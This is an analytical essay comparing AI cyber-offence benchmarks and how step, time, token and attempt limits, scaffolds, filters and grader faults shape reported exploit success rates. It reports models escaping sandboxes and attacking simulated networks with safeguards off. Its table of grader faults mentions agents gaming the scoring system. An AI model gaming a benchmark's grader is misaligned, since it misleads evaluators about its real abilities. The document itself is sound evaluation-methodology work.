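Benchmark papers don't always describe competing benchmarks accurately. Lee and Brumley write in their abstract that existing benchmarks "treat a crash as exploitation success". CVE-Bench and ExploitGym both require an attack, and Zhang and colleagues included separate Exploit tasks in BountyBench in 2025. CyberGym does count crashes, but as reproducing a vulnerability, not exploiting it. In their introduction, Lee and Brumley also write that CVE-Bench uses fuzzing harnesses and sanitizers, but its agents attack complete web applications and its grader checks for damage. They present ExploitGym's result there as a model judge's verdict and omit the flag, although a comparison table later in the paper includes both. Wang and colleagues describe the older benchmarks more accurately in their ExploitGym paper, where they list CVE-Bench and BountyBench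 as including exploitation and CyberGym as not including it.

Published accounts also conflict on who ran the ExploitBench tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors to verify. If so, Anthropic produced the benchmark's most prominent result, which was for its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. This is less worrying than it would be with a human or model judge, because the grading is automatic and the checks are published. Cheng and colleagues also write that all models received identical prompts on ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues write that they adjusted the prompts for Claude Mythos Preview.

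Secondary reports introduce further errors. Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, says that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around 50% of the vulnerabilities. In the paper, GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on at most two bugs. It gained control inside the sandbox on 13 to 22 bugs, depending on the setup, so Bugcrowd seems to have confused tier 3 with tier 2. The Decoder describes the extra prompts in one version of the test as human hints, but the software sends them automatically.

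OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because ExploitBench leaves more defences on and gives the agent less information. ExploitBench does leave more defences on than ExploitGym's default settings do. Whether it gives less information is debatable, since ExploitBench provides the patch and ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the flaw.

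The results don't support a simple ranking of the two benchmarks by difficulty either. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 27 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks (15%) but ran arbitrary code on none of the bugs in ExploitBench's main test, whereas Claude Mythos Preview did better on ExploitBench. The choice of bugs may partly explain this. ExploitBench took its bugs from a public collection called the V8 Exploit Tracker, while many of ExploitGym's came from a fuzzer.

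## Limits on steps, time, money and attempts

ExploitGym allows an agent one run of up to two hours per vulnerability. ExploitBench allows three runs of up to 300 steps each and credits the agent with everything it achieved in any of them. These differences account for part of the gap between the two benchmarks' results, because an agent that runs out of time or steps gets the same score as one that could never have solved the task.

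### What each kind of limit favours

A step, also called a turn or an iteration, is usually one round in which the model thinks, issues a command and receives the result. A step cap limits the number of rounds but not how much the model does in each. Listing a directory counts as one step, and so does reasoning for several pages and then running a script that tries a thousand inputs. The cap therefore favours models that do a lot in each step. On CyberGym, GPT-5's pass rate nearly tripled when it reasoned at length, with the cap unchanged at 100 steps.

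A time cap ends the run after a set number of minutes. It is useful for measuring practical things, such as what an agent can do overnight, but it favours models that run on fast servers. The same model may score lower when its provider is busy.

A money cap ends the run when the model fees reach a set amount. It favours cheap models, and the amount of work it allows changes with providers' prices and with how requests are sent. Lee and Brumley halved the cost of their runs by sending requests directly to model providers instead of through an intermediary, which let the providers reuse earlier processing of the same text. The agents' scores didn't change, but under a money cap the agents could have done about twice as much work.

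A token cap limits how much text the model processes, where a token is a word or part of a word. The total usually includes both what the model reads and what it writes. Most scaffolds send the history of the run back to the model at every step, so the total grows much faster than the agent's own output. A cap on total tokens therefore favours scaffolds that shorten this history. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts input, output and reasoning tokens but not those used by a judging model. A cap of the same size on output tokens alone would allow far more work.

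Agents held to the same limit on one resource can use very different amounts of another. Under ExploitBench's 300-step cap, an average run cost $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $203.93 for Claude Mythos Preview.

### ExploitBench's case for counting turns

Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns, which they describe as "the same unit of effort for every model". A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call (a request to run a command or to read or write a file). They reject money caps because prices per token vary about tenfold between their models, and time caps because providers differ in speed. Their example of the speed problem is ExploitGym, where the average number of model calls per task ranged from 54 to 444 under the same two-hour limit.

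Claude Opus 4.7 had the low figure, and it stopped by itself after 14 minutes on average. Server speed doesn't explain why it stopped with more than an hour and a half left. Calls per minute, which can be calculated from the figures Wang and colleagues report, is a fairer measure of how fast each model worked.

| Model | Average calls per task | Average minutes per task | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
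| GPT-5.5 | 375 | 70 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 444 | 104 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 286 | 67 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 289 | 102 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 175 | 76 | 2.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 246 | 118 | 2.1 |

The fastest model made 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest, so the time limit biased the comparison. It probably hurt GLM-5.1 most, since that model's runs averaged 118 of the 120 minutes allowed and the limit must have ended most of them. A turn cap has a bias of about the same size. Lee and Brumley report that output tokens per turn varied roughly threefold between the models they tested.

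They also defend counting turns rather than time, using data on how long each model took to reach each tier of their scale. At the same tier, they write, turn counts stay within about a twofold range while times differ more than tenfold. Their data only partly support this. To gain control inside V8's sandbox, Claude Mythos Preview needed 139 turns on average and GLM-5.1 needed 192, which fits the claim. But the average times of the six models that got there differed by a factor of only 2.4. For reaching the patched code, the times did differ enormously, but the turns also varied widely, from 32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 144 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

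Tool use makes turns even less uniform. One of ExploitBench's tools runs any command the agent chooses, so the agent can use a single turn to compile all of V8 or to print one line of a file.

A better argument for the turn cap is that other researchers can repeat it. A limit of 300 turns will be the same in 2028 as in 2026, but the amount of work an agent can do in two hours or for $50 will change. The turn cap is therefore good for comparing results over time, even though it doesn't equalize effort between models.

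### What a run stopped by its limit shows

A pass rate counts a run stopped by a limit as a failure, although the run shows only that the agent had not solved the task yet. Statisticians call such a result censored and treat it differently from a failure, as they do with patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

CyberGym's main runs had a limit of 100 steps. To compare scaffolds, Wang and colleagues set the limits so that each scaffold cost about $2 per task on average. In the first version of their paper, they show that nearly half of GPT-4.1's runs ended between steps 90 and 100 without a solution. The model solved only 9.4% of the tasks, so letting those runs continue could in principle have raised its score a lot.

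Most successes came between steps 20 and 80, with a peak between 20 and 40, so they had already become less common well before the cap. Another hundred steps would probably have added some successes without changing the result much. The model tested was from 2025, and a newer one may make better use of late steps.

A more direct test is to let the agent continue and record when each success arrives. The result is a success-against-budget curve, which McFadyen and colleagues define as

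S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the budget it had used when it succeeded. The last term is 1 if the budget t is at least κᵢ and 0 otherwise. If three attempts out of ten succeed, after 1, 3 and 20 million tokens, the curve rises to 10%, 20% and 30% at those points. An ordinary pass rate is the height of this curve at a single budget.

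ExploitGym's two-hour limit stopped 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Claude Mythos Preview's. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview may understate how often it ran short of time. The published averages imply that its other unsuccessful runs lasted a mean of about 109 minutes, so many must have ended just before the limit.

Wang and colleagues then gave Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing in the remaining five and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview's success count rose steeply for the first hour and was still rising after two hours, with no clear plateau.

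The two-hour limit therefore made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered Claude Mythos Preview's. With a 30-minute limit, Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept nearly all its successes, while Claude Mythos Preview, whose successful runs took 55 minutes on average, would have lost many. A short limit can thus understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

Lee and Brumley argue that their own 300-turn limit did not hold back the public models. Failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have ended at turn 300 if the limit had been the problem. This is reasonable evidence, but an agent that stops early may still be capable of more. In a second version of the test, the software prompted agents to keep going or submit what they had, and GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13.

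They also write that each step up their scale takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, and take this as a sign that a larger budget wouldn't have helped. Their averages don't show such growth. On average, Claude Mythos Preview first reached the patched code at turn 63, gained control inside the sandbox at turn 139 and got access outside it at turn 206. Each average covers only the runs that reached that step. The last has a standard deviation of 67 turns, so some of the other runs were probably on course to get out of the sandbox when the cap ended them.

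### Several attempts and several agents

An agent's result on a task can change from one run to the next, so the number of attempts is also part of the budget. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved when each task gets one attempt. Best of k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A union over agents counts a task as solved if any agent succeeds. These three measures can give very different percentages for the same runs, as this invented example with four tasks shows.

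| Task | Agent A, three attempts | Agent B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success, success, success | Success |
| 2 | Success, failure, failure | Failure |
| 3 | Failure, failure, success | Failure |
| 4 | Failure, failure, failure | Success |

Agent A succeeded in 5 of its 12 attempts, so the best estimate of its pass@1 is 42%. Its best-of-three score is 75%, because it solved three of the four tasks at least once. Agent B's pass@1 is 50%, and the union score is 100%, because at least one of the two agents solved each task. Averaging several attempts makes a pass@1 estimate more reliable but does not bias it upward, while a best-of-k score can rise as k grows but cannot fall.

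If every attempt at every task had the same chance p of succeeding, the best-of-k score would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Agent A, this formula gives 80%. Real scores tend to be lower, because repeated attempts add little on tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible for the agent.

Best of k is a fair measure of what someone could achieve by paying for k attempts, provided they can tell which one worked. With an exploit, they can usually tell by running it. But the score shouldn't be compared with another agent's pass@1, and the total budget is up to k times the limit for one run.

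ExploitBench applies best of three to each capability separately, so a model can earn one capability in its first run and another in its third. The team ran Anthropic's models five times but used only three runs for the main results, so that every model had the same number of chances. Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 bugs, or 44%, and typically succeeded in two of the three runs on those bugs. A single run would therefore probably have succeeded on about 12 bugs, or 29%.

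The model scored 21% on ExploitGym's V8 tasks, with one attempt at each, and 44% on the other benchmark, which counted the best of three attempts. About 15 of the 23 percentage points between the two scores seem to come from counting the best of three.

Wang and colleagues tested four scaffolds with GPT-4.1 on CyberGym. Individually, the scaffolds solved 7.2%, 7.4%, 9.0% and 9.4% of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly double the best individual score. The team concludes that the scaffolds have complementary abilities and that their successes overlap little. Neither conclusion follows from the combined score alone. Four runs of the same scaffold would also have solved more tasks between them than one run did, and the paper doesn't report how many. If the four sets of successes had been independent, the combined score would have been about 29%, so the scaffolds overlapped more than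 chance would predict, presumably because the same tasks were easy for all of them.

The same caution applies to the union over CyberGym's 11 models, which was 27.2% when the best model scored 17.9%.

Across the two-hour and six-hour runs, 239 ExploitGym tasks were solved at least once, while Claude Mythos Preview alone solved 157 in its two-hour runs. Wang and colleagues compare these numbers when they discuss the two-hour limit, but time explains only part of the difference. Based on the overlaps they report, all seven models together solved 190 tasks in the two-hour runs, so 33 of the 82 extra tasks came from adding other models. The six-hour runs added the other 49. If those runs were fresh attempts, some of the 49 may have been solved because the models had another attempt rather than more time.

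How a budget is divided between runs also matters. Three runs of 300 turns use as many turns as one run of 900, but a fresh start helps an agent that has gone down a wrong path, while a long run helps one that is making slow progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on benchmarks outside security. Several shorter runs were most useful for answering questions and least useful for tasks such as programming, where the agent's changes to its environment persist. Changes also persist in vulnerability tasks, but the comparison didn't include them.

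### AISI's tests with larger token budgets

AISI has published the most detailed results on how budgets affect security tests. Its tasks are mostly capture-the-flag puzzles and attacks on simulated company networks, so the size of the effect may differ for vulnerability reproduction.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, which they describe as 10 to 50 times the usual limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve. Models released before November 2025 improved substantially with the larger budgets, and those released that month improved more.

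Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require a total of 20 million, and the four after that require 40 million. Raising the success rate this way gets expensive quickly, though AISI's single runs at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

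To help choose a limit, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because more runs finish, then rises once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym cost $23 on average, but its cost per success, calculated from the average cost of all 898 runs, was about $260. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two figures are $8 and $1,300.

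McFadyen and colleagues later tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens each. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit, but the threshold for "still rising" was low. It was a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million. Each model had 355 attempts, so two more successes in that range were enough to meet it. The result shows that none of the models had completely stopped improving, but some may have had little left to gain.

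Results on simulated networks are similar. *The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, found no plateau as the budget grew. With newer models included, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons: Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean either that the model can't progress further or that the test has little left to measure.

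A larger token budget doesn't help on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum of 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and the average score rose by 0.3 percentage points.

Despite these findings, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for tracking progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit keeps new results comparable with old ones. Without it, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

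AISI's *More compute, more capability* has since estimated time horizons at both budgets. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the increase itself because it relies on extrapolation. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more.

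AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging risk. No model completed *The Last Ones* with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The latest results are from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, with their security safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team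 was defending the network. None of the 12 runs would have succeeded within ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

### What a report should state

Readers need to see the limit alongside the pass rate, including whether it applies to each attempt or to all attempts together. They also need to know how many attempts there were, how the results were combined and, for a token limit, which tokens count. The caption of one AISI chart from July 2026 gives most of this information, specifying 70 tasks, five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

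The report should also give the share of runs that hit the limit, separately from runs the agent ended itself. If 2% of runs hit the limit, a larger budget is unlikely to change the score much unless agents stop early because they know time is short. If 40% did, the pass rate is best read as a lower bound. But more budget may not help even when many runs hit the limit, as GPT-4.1's runs on CyberGym suggest, so readers also need a plot of successes against budget.

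Such a curve doesn't require separate runs at every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished runs to calculate how each would have scored had it stopped earlier. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, success rose unevenly with both money and tokens. On a set of defensive investigation tasks, runs that cost more didn't necessarily score higher. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, but an agent that knows it has only 50 steps may skip the careful reading it would do with 500, so the curve may understate success at small budgets.

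ExploitGym's main results include time-out shares for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and six-hour curves for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. More than a third of GPT-5.5's runs timed out, but without a curve for it, readers can't tell whether the 37-task gap between the two leading models would be wider or narrower at six hours. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would answer such questions.

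## Agent software, effort settings and refusals

The same model can get very different pass rates in two tests with the same budget. The result depends on the scaffold (the agent software that runs the model), the prompt, and the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. It may also depend on safeguards the provider has added to stop the model from doing security work. A pass rate measures this whole combination, but most reports list it under the model's name alone.

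### Effort settings

GPT-5's CyberGym score rose far more with extended reasoning than the scores of the three other models Wang and colleagues tested on the same 300 tasks. All four models could write more text in the extended-reasoning round.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% |
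| GPT-5 (minimal and high settings) | 7.7% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 gained 43 tasks and rose from third place to first, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained five. The benchmark's main ranking, which covers all 1,507 tasks, used GPT-5's minimal setting to save money. GPT-5 scored 7.8% in that ranking, below the older GPT-4.1 at 9.4%, so a reader who saw only those results could conclude that GPT-5 was the weaker model.

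More reasoning doesn't always improve an agent's score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model scored 62.7% at high effort on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and 59.5% at maximum effort. (The company used the lower score in its main table to avoid choosing the more flattering one.) In a security test with a time limit, long reasoning leaves the agent less time to try things out.

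Effort settings are hard to match across companies because each company defines its own. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both ran at "xhigh". That was GPT-5.5's highest setting, but Opus 4.7 also has a higher one called "max".

### A higher score for the same model

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% on CyberGym. The model had one attempt at each task, at default effort and with extended reasoning switched off, though it could call a "think" tool to reason between steps. When announcing Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 73.8%, explaining in a footnote that it had updated its "harness [scaffold] parameters to better elicit cyber capability".

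With the new parameters, the same model solved about 108 more tasks. Anthropic doesn't name the parameters in the footnote, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got more steps, more reasoning or different tools.

The revision also changes whether the newer model, Opus 4.7, appears to improve on its predecessor. It scored 73.1%, 6.5 percentage points above the predecessor's original score but 0.7 points below the revised one. The 0.7-point gap is about 11 tasks and could be due to chance, though *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*, a blog post about the launch, treats it as a regression. A flat score might also be partly deliberate, since Anthropic says it experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's security abilities.

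Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks too, from 16.5 points to 9.3. The footnote doesn't specify whether Mythos Preview's 83.1% came from the old or new parameters. If it came from the old ones, the 9.3-point gap is between two models tested under different conditions.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The four scaffolds that Wang and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 on CyberGym had similar pass rates, from 7.2% for EnIGMA to 9.4% for OpenHands. But when at least one scaffold solved a task, on average only 1.8 of the four did, partly because results vary from run to run. OpenHands often chained several shell commands, while EnIGMA and the Cybench scaffold, both built for capture-the-flag puzzles, relied more on writing scripts.

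Scaffolds can matter much more than this. On SEC-bench's smaller task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 1.2% and 12.5% depending on the scaffold. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company's purpose-built system scored about 53% on CyberGym, where earlier evaluations had reached at most about 28%. Differences in budget or test conditions could explain part of that gain. Shortly afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about as high in Anthropic's own test, so a better model and a better scaffold brought similar improvements.

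Readers can easily mistake BountyBench's published scores for a comparison of scaffolds. In the key takeaways from the first version, Zhang and colleagues give exploitation scores of 32.5% for "OpenAI Codex CLI" and 57.5% for "Claude Code" without naming the models. Codex CLI ran o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Claude Code ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The full paper adds a second model in Codex CLI and several models in the team's own scaffold.

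| Scaffold | Model | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI | o3 at high effort | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| The team's own | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 67.5% | 60% or less |

Switching Codex CLI from o4-mini to o3 raised its exploitation score by 15 percentage points, or six tasks out of 40, so the choice of model probably explains at least part of the original 25-point gap.

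The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are closer to a test of the scaffold, although the reasoning setting also differs. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold did better at exploitation, and Claude Code did much better at patching. This makes some sense, because Claude Code has special tools for reading and editing code, while the team's own agents had only a command line and at most 50 model calls. No scaffold in this comparison was best for every task.

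### ExploitBench's three variants

Lee and Brumley tried to separate the model from its scaffold by running ExploitBench in three ways. In the main variant, every model uses the same prompt, tools and simple runner. The second adds coaching, which the team introduced after seeing some models stop early. The software sends a message when the agent has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it has used three quarters of its turns, or when it stops before its turns run out. The third replaces the runner with the vendor's own scaffold, and the team tested it only for GPT-5.5.

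The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached three of the benchmark's stages, first without coaching and then with it.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | $51 → $67 |
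| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | $30 → $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | $6 → $7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |

Coaching clearly helped GPT-5.5 in the middle of the scale. Lee and Brumley conclude that it badly hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they also report that about three times as many of Gemini's runs ended early because its provider's service failed. Gemini was the only model whose average cost fell, as would be expected if technical failures cut its runs short. Its lower scores are therefore weak evidence about coaching.

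The effect of coaching on Claude Mythos Preview is also uncertain. The model ran arbitrary code on 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs across the two variants. It succeeded on 13 bugs in both variants, five only without coaching and three only with it. With that much variation, a difference of two could easily be luck.

In Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 triggered 31 bugs, gained control inside the sandbox on 20, up from 13 with the uniform runner, and ran arbitrary code on one. (Cheng and colleagues, writing a week after the paper, count two bugs with arbitrary code.) Each run cost an average of $10, about a fifth of the cost with the uniform runner. Lee and Brumley call the improvement small because it adds "one flag on one bug", but this describes only the top of their scale and leaves out the increase in bugs with control inside the sandbox.

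These results also complicate Lee and Brumley's claim that any differences in the main variant come directly from the models. With the uniform runner, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 16 bugs to 13 on control inside the sandbox, but GPT-5.5 in its own scaffold reached 20. Nobody ran Gemini in Google's scaffold, so it is unclear which model would lead if each used its own.

The uniform runner is also a scaffold, and its design may suit some models better than others. It cuts off command output after 2,000 characters and does not manage the model's working memory during long runs. Its prompt includes a rule against giving up, so even the version without coaching contains some encouragement.

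### Refusals, filters and early stopping

An agent can fail a task without seriously trying it. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Wang and colleagues had switched off OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters by joining the companies' programmes for approved security researchers. But these programmes remove only the checks that run while a model is in use, so a model may still refuse because of its training.

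The refusals probably had little effect on the scores. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 of the 862 tasks it didn't refuse. If the 36 it refused were of typical difficulty, it would have solved about two of them.

Filters made a far bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5 and used the default prompt, its successes fell from 120 to zero. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, it made an average of 4.4 model requests and got no further than surveying the target. The model's ability was the same in both tests, so the zero is evidence only of how the filters respond to the benchmark's default prompt.

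Some failures come from a mismatch between the model and its scaffold. o4-mini scored 2.5% on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues found that it often asked the user to confirm a step and then ended the run, though no user was there to answer. They didn't see this behaviour in the other ten models. In Codex CLI, o4-mini tied for the best patching score on BountyBench. Patching is a different task, but the result suggests that o4-mini could complete security tasks unsupervised in a suitable scaffold. A scaffold that automatically replied "continue" might have raised its CyberGym score.

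It is harder to tell why Claude Opus 4.7 did badly on ExploitGym. It often stopped early, which kept its average cost per run to $3.40, compared with $21.76 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which succeeded on more tasks. The efforts to limit its security abilities in training may have contributed to its poor results, and the prompt may also have suited it less well. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than earlier models and advises users to adjust their prompts and scaffolds.

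ExploitBench gives some evidence on whether persistence would have helped. Its coaching prompted models to continue whenever they stopped early, which raised Opus 4.7's average cost by more than half. The model triggered three more bugs and escaped the sandbox on one, but the number on which it gained control inside the sandbox stayed at 12. Stopping early seems to have reduced its success only slightly, at least on this benchmark. The result might differ on ExploitGym's easier targets, which could be tested by rerunning the abandoned tasks with a request to continue.

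A pass rate doesn't distinguish refusals, blocked runs and runs that the agent ended itself from runs in which the agent tried and couldn't do the task. Benchmark teams can avoid this by publishing separate counts of the first three.

### What a model can do and what its users can get

Some readers want to know the most a model could do when skilled people use it, while others want to know what a customer can get from the product as sold. These require different settings, so a single test can't measure both well.

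To measure ability, testers should turn off filters, use a scaffold that suits the model and choose the effort setting that works best. They should also follow up when a model refuses or asks for confirmation. Wang and colleagues chose their ExploitGym settings largely for this purpose. Even then, the result is a lower bound on ability, because someone may later find better settings, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym.

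To measure what the product provides, testers should keep the filters and default settings, and count blocked requests as failures. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ExploitGym by this standard and 13% with the filters off. The higher figure is relevant to approved security researchers, who can get access without the filters. For a model that anyone can download and run, a company's filters offer no protection.

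Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the product page for a more recent model, describes a setup between these two. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and when they blocked it from a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished it. The resulting score may be a fair guide to what customers get, but it partly measures a different model. The software company Zapier ran another test on the page without a substitute model and counted each safeguard intervention as a failure. Anthropic says this produced a lower score than customers would see.

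ExploitBench doesn't fully fit either category because Lee and Brumley used the public models through their ordinary programming interfaces, as a customer would, but in a runner that no vendor supplies. Filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym, but they can't have done so on ExploitBench, where the model triggered most of the bugs. Lee and Brumley don't explain the difference. It could come from the account's permissions, the prompt or the filters in force at the time, so researchers need to report these details along with the scores.

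### Who ran the tests

Independent researchers produced some of the best-known results, and the models' developers produced others. Wang and colleagues ran the original CyberGym tests, and Zhang and colleagues ran BountyBench. Anthropic produced both CyberGym scores for Opus 4.6. Published accounts differ on who ran the Claude models on ExploitBench. The work of running ExploitGym was shared.

| Model on ExploitGym | Scaffold | Effort setting | Tests run by |
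|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | max | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | max | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | xhigh | The benchmark team |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | xhigh | The benchmark team |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | xhigh | The benchmark team |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | high | The benchmark team |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | auto | The benchmark team |

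A developer knows its own model well and may get more out of it than an outsider would. This helps when measuring the most the model can do, but it makes a comparison unfair if the other models don't get the same attention.

ExploitGym has this problem to some degree, because only Claude Mythos Preview received the extra instruction file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that instructions tailored to a model may improve its success rate. They don't report a run of Mythos Preview without the file, so the file's effect on the model's 37-task lead over GPT-5.5 is unknown. The file is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Mythos Preview was also far ahead on ExploitBench, whose main variant gave all models the same prompt.

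The same model name can refer to versions with different abilities. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a version of Mythos Preview from before April 2026, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks. The April version was much better at developing exploits. Wang and colleagues list the dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 they tested on ExploitGym but give no dated version for Mythos Preview.

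## Tasks and graders that give the wrong answer

A pass rate accurately measures an agent's ability only if the agent passes the tasks it can do and fails the ones it can't. Four faults can prevent this, and they don't all move the pass rate in the same direction.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defective task | The description concerns a different flaw from the one behind the reference crash | Lowers it, though some defects make a task easier |
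| Grader that accepts wrong work | The grader counts an attempted attack as a successful one | Raises it |
| Remembered or looked-up answer | The model saw the patch in training, or downloads it during the run | Raises it |
| Score-seeking | The agent works on the scoring system instead of the vulnerability | Raises it if the attempt succeeds, and otherwise wastes the agent's budget |

### Defective tasks in CyberGym

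The security company depthfirst noticed failures on CyberGym that didn't seem to reflect a lack of skill. Some came from limits in the test software, some from mismatched sanitizer reports or crash traces, and some from disagreements between the description, the patch and the reference crash. depthfirst concludes that the benchmark has a "noisy practical ceiling", so the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the test. It doesn't report how many of these failures it found. TrendAI's score of 97% suggests that the ceiling is high, since at most 3% of the tasks, or about 45, can be impossible to pass.

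Ding and Wu later compared each task's materials with its reference crash and found an inconsistency in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). The table shows how GLM-5.3 did on tasks with and without an inconsistency.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Pass rate | Pass rate if the file must trigger the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| A flaw that fits the description remains in the post-patch version | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
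| The description and the patch both concern a different flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

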